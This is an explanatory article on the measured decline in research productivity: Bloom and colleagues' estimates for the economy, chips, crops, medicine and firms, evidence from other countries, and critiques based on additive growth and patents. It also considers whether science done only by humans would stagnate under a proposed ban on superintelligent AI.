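# Declining research productivity and whether science done only by humans would stagnate

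## What research productivity is and what stagnation would mean

Research productivity is the amount of economic growth that a given amount of research yields. Economists measure it by comparing an economy's productivity growth with the number of researchers or the amount spent on research. In rich countries, research has expanded for decades without growth speeding up, so a percentage point of growth now takes many more researchers than it used to. If that continues while the supply of researchers stops growing, progress in science and technology might nearly stop, or stop entirely. Economists and people who study humanity's long-run future disagree about whether this would happen if only humans did science.

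Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021). Research employment has grown faster. Across the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, it rose by 4.1 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8 percent a year from 2003 to 2018, to more than three and a half times its 1981 level. The expansion has continued, with researchers rising from 0.8 percent of all employment in the average member country in 2015 to 1.1 percent in 2024 (OECD 2026). A separate OECD (2026) release puts world spending on research and development in 2024 at perhaps $3.8 trillion. If more researchers meant proportionally faster growth, living standards in OECD countries would have risen at an increasing rate over the past two generations, but they have not.

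### Ideas, and how economists infer them

In growth economics, an idea is a piece of knowledge that can raise productivity and that any number of people can use at once. Economists call the second property nonrivalry, and Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, put it at the centre of growth theory. A barrel of oil or an hour of a surgeon's time is rival, because one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives one of Romer's favourite examples of a nonrival idea, oral rehydration therapy. Some salts, minerals and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, will save a child who is dying of dehydration from diarrhoea. The ingredients are rival, but the recipe can serve a million children as well as it serves one.

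Because ideas are nonrival, a firm that wants to double its output of an antibiotic can build a second plant with the same equipment and equally skilled chemists, without having to invent the antibiotic again. Doubling the physical inputs doubles output even with no new ideas, so doubling them while also improving the ideas more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

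Many people can use the same idea at once, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas. The code for a spreadsheet, once written, can help every worker who has a computer. The computer itself makes only one worker more productive, so the effect of computers depends on the number per worker. This is why growth economists care about the total number of researchers in the world, and why comparing research and growth country by country can mislead. Luxembourg's income, as Jones points out, does not depend on the ideas of its own researchers.

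Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they usually infer the stock of ideas from total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates TFP by dividing an index of output by an index of labour and capital combined. According to its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in American private business outside farming rose by 2.6 percent in 2025, combined inputs by 1.7 percent and TFP by 0.8 percent (the figures are rounded). TFP growth has averaged 0.9 percent a year since 1987. It slowed to 0.6 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 and has averaged 1.0 percent since.

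TFP is a residual, so it captures more than new ideas. The Bureau says that it reflects efficiency, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses as well as technology. Measured TFP fell in Italy and Spain over two decades, though neither country lost the knowledge of how to make things. Jones's explanation is that capital and labour ended up in the wrong places. He also guesses, while acknowledging that the number is rough, that a little under a quarter of American TFP growth since the 1950s came from better use of people and resources, in large part because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. A fair part of measured TFP growth may therefore come from something other than new ideas.

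### The growth identity

Research productivity comes out of a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a country's 1,000 researchers raise its productivity by 2 percent a year, its research productivity is 2 percent per thousand researchers. If a generation later it employs 4,000 researchers and its productivity still grows by 2 percent a year, research productivity has fallen to 0.5 percent per thousand, a quarter of what it was. If growth had also slipped to 1 percent, research productivity would be an eighth of its original level.

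The equation is true by definition, because research productivity means the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. But many growth models also assume that this ratio stays constant, which could be false. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption. It measured the number of researchers by "research effort", which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. This shows how many researchers the money could hire, so higher salaries don't count as more effort. The paper found that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

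Growth in research effort accounts for a factor of 23 in the 41-fold fall in research productivity. Slower TFP growth accounts for the rest, which is less than a factor of two. The size of the measured decline therefore depends mostly on whether research effort was counted correctly. If the statistics exaggerate the growth in effort, they also exaggerate the decline.

A fall in research productivity does not by itself slow progress, because more researchers can make up for it. This happened in computer chips, where density kept doubling about every two years, although by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The online essay *Draft for comment* makes the same point in its subtitle, that harder-to-find ideas do not imply stagnation. It also contrasts two economists' views. Robert Gordon seems to think a slowdown is natural, while Tyler Cowen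 treats the present one as temporary.

### Constant gains and constant percentages

The identity works in percentages, and Bloom and colleagues count anything that raises productivity by a fixed percentage as one idea. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Suppose a productivity index stands at 100 and a fixed team of researchers adds 2 points to it every year. The index grows 2 percent in the first year. After fifty years it has reached 200, and the same 2 points add only 1 percent. By the identity, research productivity has halved, even though the same number of researchers add as many points as before. To keep growth at 2 percent, the team would have had to raise its yearly contribution to more than 5 points by then. Whether ideas got harder to find in this economy depends on whether "as much progress as last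 year" means the same number of points or the same percentage, which arithmetic cannot determine.

Real economies may behave in this way. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) set American TFP at 1 in 1947 and found that it rose by about 0.025 each year, which is 2.5 percent growth at the start and about 1 percent sixty years later. They fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the data up to 1983 and used each to forecast TFP up to 2019. The linear forecast was close, while the exponential one was too high. But the yearly increase grew markedly around 1930, which neither model could have predicted.

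Constant gains only partly resolve the puzzle, because the hypothetical team stayed the same size while the real number of researchers multiplied. If an economy needs 23 times as much research effort to make the same yearly gain, each unit of effort yields one twenty-third as much, even when gains are measured in points.

### Three meanings of stagnation

People use "stagnation" to mean that progress slows but never ends, that it approaches a ceiling, or that knowledge is lost. These outcomes differ enormously in the long run. The table shows an invented productivity index that starts at 100 in three cases: steady exponential growth (for comparison), a slowdown, and a ceiling.

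| Years from the start | Grows 2% a year | Gains 2 points a year | Gains 2 points at first, then 1% less each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 149 | 140 | 136 |
| 50 | 269 | 200 | 179 |
| 100 | 724 | 300 | 227 |
| 500 | about 2 million | 1,100 | 299 |

In a slowdown, productivity keeps rising and eventually passes any given level. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) expects living standards in the distant future to keep improving while growth rates converge to zero. Growth can also slow to a lower constant rate. Charles Jones roughly estimates that American living standards would grow 0.3 percent a year once schooling and the share of people in research stop rising. At that rate, incomes would double about every 230 years, compared with every 35 years now.

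With a ceiling, progress also never quite stops, but the gains shrink so fast that their total is finite. The index in the last column will never pass 300. Jones derives a ceiling of this kind if the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage every year for ever, as it might with a shrinking population. Such a ceiling comes from a shortage of research, so a civilisation could level off far short of technological maturity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for having capabilities close to the limit of what physics allows.

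A slowdown and a ceiling look similar for a long time. After twenty years the two columns reach 140 and 136, a gap that ordinary noise in the statistics could easily hide, and the growth rate in both is falling toward zero. A few decades of falling growth rates are therefore poor evidence about whether a slowdown or a ceiling lies ahead.

Stagnation differs from loss of knowledge, in which the stock of ideas shrinks. Ideas do not wear out with use, but people can forget them. Jones's example is the concrete of ancient Rome, which later builders had to reinvent. The basic equation for new ideas in his 2021 model has no term for forgetting, so the stock of ideas can grow slowly or level off but cannot fall. The model therefore cannot show how likely a loss is. Falling TFP does not necessarily mean that knowledge has been lost either, as Italy and Spain show.

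### Science without AI researchers

Human-only science is research that people direct and carry out, with computers as instruments but with no AI systems working as researchers. Telescope control software and statistics packages are instruments. Narrow machine-learning tools are the borderline case. A program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence does something no biologist could do by hand, and it may save years of laboratory work. It is still reasonable to call the program an instrument as long as people pick the protein, decide what to use the shape for and notice when the answer looks wrong. The distinction is harder to make when someone links many such tools into a system that chooses the next experiment.

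Some people propose never building systems beyond that line. In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording excludes a protein predictor but probably includes a system that could replace a human scientist, since research draws on many abilities. The campaign group Stop AI also wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently.

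Many supporters of a prohibition on superintelligent machines want to keep narrow AI tools. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore asks for rapid work on AI that helps to cure diseases but calls superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". Others object only to building such machines now. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against racing ahead but would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

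Critics of a permanent ban on advanced AI argue that progress would end without it. Some of them start from the view that most of the people who will ever live may live in the far future. They think that if humanity stayed on Earth, about as well off as today, until a supervolcano or an asteroid destroyed it, the loss would be nearly as bad as extinction this century. Their argument holds only if progress hits a ceiling, knowledge is lost, or progress is so slow that the disaster comes first. If human-only science just slows down, people would reach the same technologies later, and the harm from the ban would be the delay and whatever might destroy them during it.

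## How research productivity is measured and how far it has fallen

Most of the evidence for a fall in research productivity comes from Bloom and colleagues, who released a working paper in 2017 and published a revised version in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They applied one method to the whole American economy, to computer chips, crops, medicines and diseases, and to more than a thousand companies. Other economists have since applied versions of it to Germany, China and Japan. Research productivity fell in nearly every case, but the measured speed of the fall depends heavily on the data used.

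### The method

The first step in measuring research productivity is to choose a measure of progress and calculate its growth rate. The measure is total factor productivity (TFP) for the whole economy, the number of transistors on a chip for semiconductors, and yield per acre for corn.

The second step is to divide research spending by the skilled wage, which gives research effort in "effective researchers". Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree as the wage. If a laboratory's budget rises from $10 million to $30 million while the skilled wage rises from $50,000 to $100,000, its research effort grows by half, from 200 effective researchers to 300. Laboratories also buy equipment, so effective researchers measure resources rather than headcount.

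The last step is to divide the growth rate by research effort. If the laboratory's product improved by 2 percent a year throughout, its research productivity has fallen by a third.

Dividing research spending by wages matters because wages grow faster than prices in a growing economy. If a fixed number of researchers sustained steady growth, their pay would rise along with everyone else's, so research spending would go up every year even after adjusting for inflation. Dividing growth by that spending would show a fall in research productivity that had not happened.

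Measuring research effort by wages also partly adjusts for talent. If laboratories hire the best people first, later recruits earn less and so add less to measured effort. But as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. The graduate wage would then rise too slowly, and measured research effort would grow faster than actual effort. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of the graduate wage and got similar results.

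Bloom and colleagues' null hypothesis is that research productivity is constant. If so, a constant number of researchers produces steady exponential growth, and doubling the number doubles the growth rate permanently. National statistics seem to refute this, but some economists had already proposed a way it could still be true. Suppose an economy makes 100 products, and ten researchers improve each one by 2 percent a year. If the economy expands to 200 products, still with ten researchers each, the number of researchers doubles but growth stays at 2 percent. Research productivity for the whole economy has halved, even though no team has become worse at improving its product. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single products and firms.

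### The American economy

For the United States as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares average TFP growth in each decade with investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year and research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year. Over the whole period, these rates produce the 23-fold rise in effort and 41-fold fall in productivity already mentioned. At that rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant.

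Research productivity fell unevenly. It dropped by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s but only by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, which implies a halving about every 26 years. In the 1990s it rose slightly because TFP growth recovered by more than research effort increased. The 13-year halving time therefore depends heavily on the steeper decline before the 1980s and may be too pessimistic as a guide to the future.

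These calculations also assume that twice as many researchers do twice as much effective research, though researchers may partly repeat each other's work. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to the power of a duplication parameter, λ. If λ is below one, each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Bloom and colleagues assume a value of one but also test 3/4. With λ at 3/4, the 23-fold rise in effort counts as a rise of about 10.5-fold, and the 41-fold fall in research productivity shrinks to about 19-fold. Duplication could account for a good part of the measured fall, but a large fall would remain.

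Errors in measuring growth are less likely to explain the result. In the 2020 version, Bloom and colleagues point out that research effort in their cases typically doubles every 10 to 15 years. If research productivity were constant, true growth rates would have to double just as often. Statisticians may well have missed a percentage point of growth every year, but adding a point to every year would not make the growth rate keep doubling.

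### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treat this as constant growth of 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. (The rate is continuously compounded. Over a full year the number rises by about 41 percent.)

To measure research effort, the economists added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide and divided the total by the skilled wage. Firms such as IBM and Samsung make many other things, so they used patents to estimate how much of those firms' research concerned semiconductors. This gives the 18-fold rise in effort mentioned earlier. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed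 constant, 18 times the effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and the number of transistors would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

The size of the fall depends on which research counts. It is 8-fold with the narrowest definition of semiconductor research and 26-fold with the broadest. Counting only Intel's research makes it 347-fold, because Intel was tiny in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research. Leaving out firms that mattered early on and have since faded can therefore greatly overstate the fall. Bloom and colleagues included companies such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor for this reason, but acknowledge they may still have undercounted early research.

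In the 2020 version, Bloom and colleagues check this result with a measure that does not rely on counting transistors, TFP growth in the semiconductor industry. By this measure, research productivity fell by a factor of 5 to 13 from 1975 to 2011, so the 18-fold figure is toward the high end of plausible estimates.

### Crops and medicine

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton by growth in yield per acre. Yield per farmer would also have reflected better tractors, which crop research did not produce. Yields of all four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. They measured research effort in two ways, first counting only research on seeds (breeding and genetic modification) and then adding research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

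| Case | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6.1 | 12 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
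| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7 | 0.6 (a rise) |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| All cancers, by publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| All cancers, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14 | 4.8 |
| Breast cancer, by publications | 1975–2006 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Breast cancer, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 |
| Heart disease, by publications | 1968–2011 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
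| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |

Cotton is the only case in which a measure of research productivity rose over the whole period. When research on crop protection is included, effort grew by only 70 percent, while the figures imply that the growth rate of cotton yields almost tripled. If only seed research counts, effort grew more than tenfold and research productivity fell. The broader measure seems fairer, since a pesticide that saves part of the harvest also raises yields. It also makes the fall in productivity much smaller for the other crops.

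For medicines, progress is measured by the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of their 1970 level by 2014. Each approval counts the same, whether for a breakthrough cancer drug or a slightly better antacid, so this measure cannot show whether the typical new drug has become more valuable.

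Bloom and colleagues also measured how many years of life people gained as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell. They counted years rather than percentages because American life expectancy has risen steadily by 1.8 years per decade since 1950. They could not find research spending by disease, so they counted the publications on each disease and, separately, those that reported clinical trials.

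The productivity of cancer research rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but with just over one year by 2006. Research in a young field may get easier at first, perhaps because researchers need time to develop good tools, so measuring a decline from the peak can exaggerate the long-run trend.

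The medical figures are weaker evidence than those for chips or crops, because publication counts are a poor substitute for spending. If scientists now split the same amount of work into more papers, research effort has grown less than the number of papers. For all cancers together, research productivity barely fell when effort was measured by publications, but fell almost fivefold when effort was measured by trials.

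### Companies

Research on chips, corn and cancer might be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also used the accounts of companies listed on American stock exchanges. They measured each firm's progress by its growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over a decade, and divided this by its research effort. Sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. The economists justify these measures on the grounds that more productive firms tend to expand, and that share prices and later growth tend to rise with patents.

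Measured by sales, research productivity fell by a factor of 3.9 in the 1,712 firms with two decades of data, 9.2 in the 469 with three decades, and 40 in the 149 with four. Across all the measures and samples, the average fall was about 9 percent a year. Firms varied widely, and in the two-decade sample research productivity rose in 22 percent of them. It was roughly constant in fewer than 5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which every firm's research productivity stays the same.

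The economists left out any decade in which a firm's measure of progress shrank, reasoning that innovation does not cause shrinkage. This could bias the result, so they also tried keeping those decades and setting any growth rate below 1 percent to 1 percent. In the three-decade sample, research productivity then fell 7.9-fold instead of 9.2-fold. A harder problem is that companies often grow quickly when they are young and slowly once they are large, even if their laboratories work as well as ever. This may account for part of the fall within firms.

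The 2020 version includes a broader check using the US Census of Manufacturing, in which Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by 7.8 percent a year. It fell by 6.0 percent a year when they counted scientists directly instead of using spending, so the decline does not depend on dividing spending by the graduate wage.

### The difficulty parameter

Research productivity might fall because each advance makes the next one harder. Bloom and colleagues express this by letting it depend on the stock of ideas, A:

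growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here S is research effort and α is a constant. The difficulty parameter, β, sets how fast research productivity falls as the stock of ideas, A, rises. Each doubling of A divides research productivity by 2^β. If β is zero, research productivity stays at α, as the null hypothesis requires. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves research productivity, so the same growth rate then takes twice as many researchers.

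If A grows by 1 percent, research productivity falls by about β percent. Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of A therefore gives an estimate of β:

- For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while density grew by 35 percent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2.
- For the American economy, research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year while TFP grew by about 1.5 percent, so β is 5.1/1.5, or 3.4.

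Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. Yet β, which measures how steeply research productivity falls for a given amount of progress, is far lower for chips because they improved so much. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling reduced research productivity by only about 13 percent. TFP growing at 1.5 percent a year takes 46 years to double, and with a β of 3.4 that doubling reduces research productivity by about 90 percent. Nearly every industry uses computers, so demand for better chips was strong enough to justify hiring ever more researchers to improve them.

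The value of β also depends on how progress is measured. A chip's density rises with the square of how finely its makers can draw the circuits. If Bloom and colleagues had used fineness instead of density, measured progress would have been half as fast, the fall in research productivity would have been the same, and β would have been 0.4. That is still far below 3.4, but because the choice of measure can double β, small differences in β between industries reveal little.

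Their other estimates of β vary widely. They are around 1 for listed firms (from 0.9 to 1.8, depending on the measure) and mostly between 2.5 and 7.2 for crops, although the cotton measure that includes crop protection gives −0.9. For the whole economy, a duplication parameter of 3/4 would lower β from 3.4 to about 2.7. The formula also treats the growing stock of ideas as the only cause of the fall in research productivity. If something else, such as heavier regulation, caused part of the fall, the true β is lower. A value of about 3 is a reasonable but rough summary of the American data.

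### Germany, China and Japan

The United States grew unusually fast after the Second World War, so its declining research productivity might have been a return to normal. Boeing and Hünermund tested this in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (2020) by applying the company-level method to Germany and China.

The German data come from an official innovation survey that covered 64,902 firms between 1992 and 2017. Participation is voluntary and few firms answered for long enough, so each estimate uses between 230 and 1,317 firms. Research productivity fell by 7.8 percent a year when measured by sales, 7.0 percent by employment, 3.7 percent by sales of new products and 2.4 percent by sales per worker. The average decline is 5.2 percent a year, which halves research productivity about every 13 years.

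Boeing and Hünermund note that the German rate is very close to the American one, but they are comparing German firms with the whole American economy. In American listed firms followed over two decades, research productivity fell by 13.6 percent a year measured by sales, 10.3 percent by employment and 7.9 percent by sales per worker. German firms did considerably better on all three measures. The samples differ, since the German survey includes many small unlisted companies, but the German data support the direction of the American result more than its size.

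In China, research productivity in listed firms fell by an average of 23.8 percent a year between 2001 and 2019, halving every three years, while research effort grew by more than 20 percent a year. The share of listed firms doing any research rose from 40 percent in the first decade to 91 percent in the second. Until then, Chinese growth had relied mainly on capital investment, so the method attributes growth to a small number of early researchers who did not cause it. Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating the 23.8 percent figure. Within the second decade, productivity fell by only 7.3 percent a year.

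The Japanese evidence is less clear. Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019), in *On the Decline of R&D Efficiency*, used industry-level data to compare 1996–2005 with 2006–2015. When they left out 2009, the year of the global financial crisis, TFP growth per unit of research effort rose in most Japanese manufacturing industries. When they included 2009, research productivity in manufacturing fell in all five countries they compared, least in Japan and most in the United States, with Britain, France and Germany in between. A statistical test did not confirm a fall in Japanese manufacturing, but research productivity in Japan's information services dropped sharply.

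A conclusion that depends on how one year is treated is fragile, and two decades may be too short to measure a trend in TFP growth, which is erratic. In a later essay for the OECD, Miyagawa concludes from two measures that research productivity in Japan did decline between the 2000s and the 2010s.

### American manufacturing up to 2022

The most recent American evidence comes from *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026), which found that output per hour in manufacturing grew by about 3.5 percent a year from 1987 to 2007 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2022. Growth in total factor productivity fell from about 1.3 percent a year to near zero. Companies' research spending nevertheless rose relative to both output and employment.

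Lashkari and Pearce also divided research spending by skilled wages, but otherwise used a different method from Bloom and colleagues. They split the years since 1987 into four-year periods and estimated how much an industry's research in one period raised its productivity in the next, after allowing for how productive it already was. The estimated effect was between a third and a half smaller with data up to 2022 than with data up to 2006. The longer sample includes the early years, so the effect since 2006 alone has probably fallen by more, but there were too few later periods to estimate it separately.

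The results for individual firms are weaker. In one version, 10 percent more research went with higher output per worker in the next period, by about 1 percent in the early data and about 0.7 percent in the full sample. The difference narrowed once Lashkari and Pearce controlled for changes that affected all firms at the same time. They argue that industry data are more reliable because firms benefit from each other's research, and estimates for single firms leave out that benefit.

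The slowdown also affected large and small firms in both fast-growing and slow-growing industries. The most productive firms were an exception, and some sped up, but they employ too few people to affect the total much. Their performance fits poorly with the idea that the technological leaders have run out of things to discover.

Lashkari and Pearce say their estimates cannot distinguish a real change in how research produces knowledge from a shift toward harder problems or toward work whose benefits productivity statistics don't measure. They also cite a 2025 paper in which Ando, Bessen and Wang conclude that ideas are not getting harder to find. Both papers could be right if knowledge now becomes obsolete faster, or if firms learn less from each other's research than they used to.

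## Whether ideas or only growth have become harder to find

Bloom and colleagues measured research and growth, and inferred that ideas had become harder to find. Most of their critics accept that growth takes more research than it used to, but doubt that discovery itself has become harder. They argue that percentage growth may be a poor measure of how many ideas are found, and that an economy can fail to use the ideas it has.

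### Percentages or fixed amounts

As soon as the working paper appeared, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) asked in *Should-Read* why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. He saw nothing surprising in a typical innovation adding less to people's well-being now that they are much richer. An extra $1,000 a year matters far more to a poor family than to a rich one. If well-being depends on percentage changes in income, percentages are a sensible measure of what research does for people, but they may be a bad measure of how hard the research was.

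Philippon's case that TFP grows by fixed amounts rests on data from 23 countries over 129 years, in which a straight line predicted TFP better than an exponential curve in every country. The line for the United States bends only once, around 1930, as electricity spread through industry. Older European data suggest further bends in the late 1600s and the early 1800s. The model is therefore linear only in pieces, as the online essay *Is growth linear, not exponential?* points out, and a line that bends upward every century or so can look much like an exponential curve over a long period. Growth in the coming centuries would then depend on whether another technology as important as electricity comes along, which nobody can predict from the current trend.

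A researcher's contribution in points equals the contribution in percent multiplied by the level of productivity at the time. American TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the 41-fold fall in research productivity becomes about 14-fold when progress is counted in points. Crop yields only doubled, so counting in points at most halves the measured fall for crops. The figures for cancer and heart disease do not change, because they already count years of life.

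For computer chips, counting the transistors added instead of the doublings reverses the result. Research effort per doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip rose more than two-million-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added over 100,000 times as many transistors as a researcher in 1971. Chip research has surely not become 100,000 times easier. Neither unit measures difficulty directly, and for a quantity that grows this fast, whether research appears to have become harder or easier depends on the unit chosen.

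Each researcher's yearly gain in points rises as technology improves if the difficulty parameter, β, is below 1, and shrinks if β is above 1. The parameter is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the American economy, where each doubling of TFP would cut a researcher's yearly gain in points by about four-fifths. So DeLong's doubt makes the economy-wide decline smaller without removing it. Philippon's straight line also may not be a safe forecast for a world with a constant number of researchers, because it fits a period in which research effort multiplied. If β is above 1, the line would flatten once effort stopped growing.

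### Other brakes on growth

The online essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues that Bloom and colleagues' data fit infinitely many combinations of how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much researchers duplicate each other's work, and how much output a new idea yields. It compares the economy to a car that burns ever more fuel without accelerating any faster, which could be because its engine is wearing out or because it is climbing a hill.

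That is a fair criticism of any precise value of β, but it is harder to argue that β is zero. For β to be zero, either the extra researchers added nothing, or something else held back growth by a steadily increasing amount for seventy years as research expanded. An economist who thinks that ideas are as easy to find as ever has to identify what else held back growth.

Tadepalli, in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, gives an example of how growth could slow without ideas becoming harder to find. Suppose plant breeders keep producing better seeds, but farmers do not hear about them or think them too risky to plant. Farm yields would then stagnate even though the research was going well. Bloom and colleagues would count this as a fall in research productivity, because they infer the production of new ideas from yields.

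### Counting patents

Testing this requires measuring ideas separately from growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) does this by counting patents. It links American patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021 and examines two steps in turn, from research to patents and from patents to growth. Earlier work relied heavily on publicly listed companies, whose share of American patents fell from 63 to 55 percent over the period.

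Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level, but they fell among listed companies. The calculation covers only firms in official research surveys, which hold around 60 percent of patents, so the label "all firms" slightly overstates its coverage. Dividing research spending by skilled wages instead of adjusting it for inflation, as Bloom and colleagues do, would make the rise larger if those wages grew faster than prices.

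Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that did 10 percent more research obtained about 2.5 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it obtained 4.6 percent more. These correlations may not show the effect of research alone, because a firm with a promising new technology may raise its research budget and file more patents for the same reason. But that could explain the increase only if such technologies had become more important over time, which would be odd if ideas were running out.

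In a third test, Fort and colleagues estimated how many patents the average firm obtained in each five-year period after allowing for the research it did. This number fell steadily in only 2 of 18 versions of the calculation, and they conclude that there is no systematic decline. But one of those two is the most direct version, which compares ordinary patents with research spending. In that version, patents grew much more slowly than research spending alone would predict.

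The second step, from patents to growth, does not seem to have weakened. In the first period, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. Growth that patents do not account for did decline. The table shows how Fort and colleagues divide the sales growth of patenting firms. These are less than 1 percent of all firms but produced between 28 and 72 percent of total sales growth, depending on the period.

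| Five-year period | Total sales growth (points) | Linked to patents | Linked to employment | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Figures are rounded. The last column covers firm size and age, plus whatever affected all these firms at once, including the financial crisis and any decline in how much firms gain from each other's ideas.

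### Whether patents measure ideas

Firms keep some inventions secret, patent some worthless ones, and sometimes file patents mainly to obstruct competitors. A rise in patents could therefore reflect legal work as much as research. Fort and colleagues tried to address this by counting citations from other firms' patents, and by counting "breakthroughs", which are patents whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Both measures rose relative to research spending. Breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet, then dropped, but ended the period higher than they began.

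The steady link between patents and growth is better evidence that patents have kept their value, since a large increase in worthless patents should have weakened it. But the link doesn't measure ideas that nobody patents, such as a better way to run a warehouse or most basic science. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth than patented ones, and that they may have become scarcer.

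The choice of unit matters here too, because patent counts are absolute amounts, whereas Bloom and colleagues ask about percentages. Suppose the stock of patents doubles while patents per researcher rise by half. Each researcher now produces more patents than before but adds a quarter less, in percentage terms, to the stock. With a β of zero, patents per researcher would have had to double as well. Fort and colleagues accept that, in their estimates, more research brings more patents but not necessarily faster growth in patents. Their results are good evidence against the claim that a patentable idea takes more research than it did in 1977. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that sustaining exponential growth takes more research, which is what Bloom and colleagues' paper is mostly about.

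### Weaker competition

Tadepalli thinks that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. The essay relies partly on a finding in the 2025 version of Fort and colleagues' study that the average patent's stock-market value had fallen, as measured by how far a company's share price moves when it receives a patent. Tadepalli infers that firms are making better technologies and getting smaller rewards for them. But the value would also fall if the typical patent now protected a smaller invention, as would be expected if ideas were getting harder to find. The measure also exists only for listed companies, the group in which patents per research dollar fell.

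The case for a market failure rests more on how sales are divided between more and less productive firms. For example, an industry might have two firms with equal workforces, one producing 100 units per worker and the other 50, for an average of 75. If the better firm invents something that raises its output to 120 units per worker and the workforce stays evenly split, the average rises to 85. If the better firm also expands to 80 percent of the workforce, the average rises to 106. If it shrinks to 30 percent instead, the average falls to 71 despite the invention.

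Asterisk reports that in 2017 Decker and colleagues found something like the last case in the United States. The average firm's productivity kept growing at its old rate, but less productive firms gained market share. Akcigit and Ates compared possible reasons why American business had become less dynamic, including taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm, and found that nearly all of the decline came from lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders. They interpret this as slower spread of knowledge. Tadepalli points out that firms in their model might fail to catch up for other reasons, and says nobody has a clear answer to why markets stopped rewarding innovative firms.

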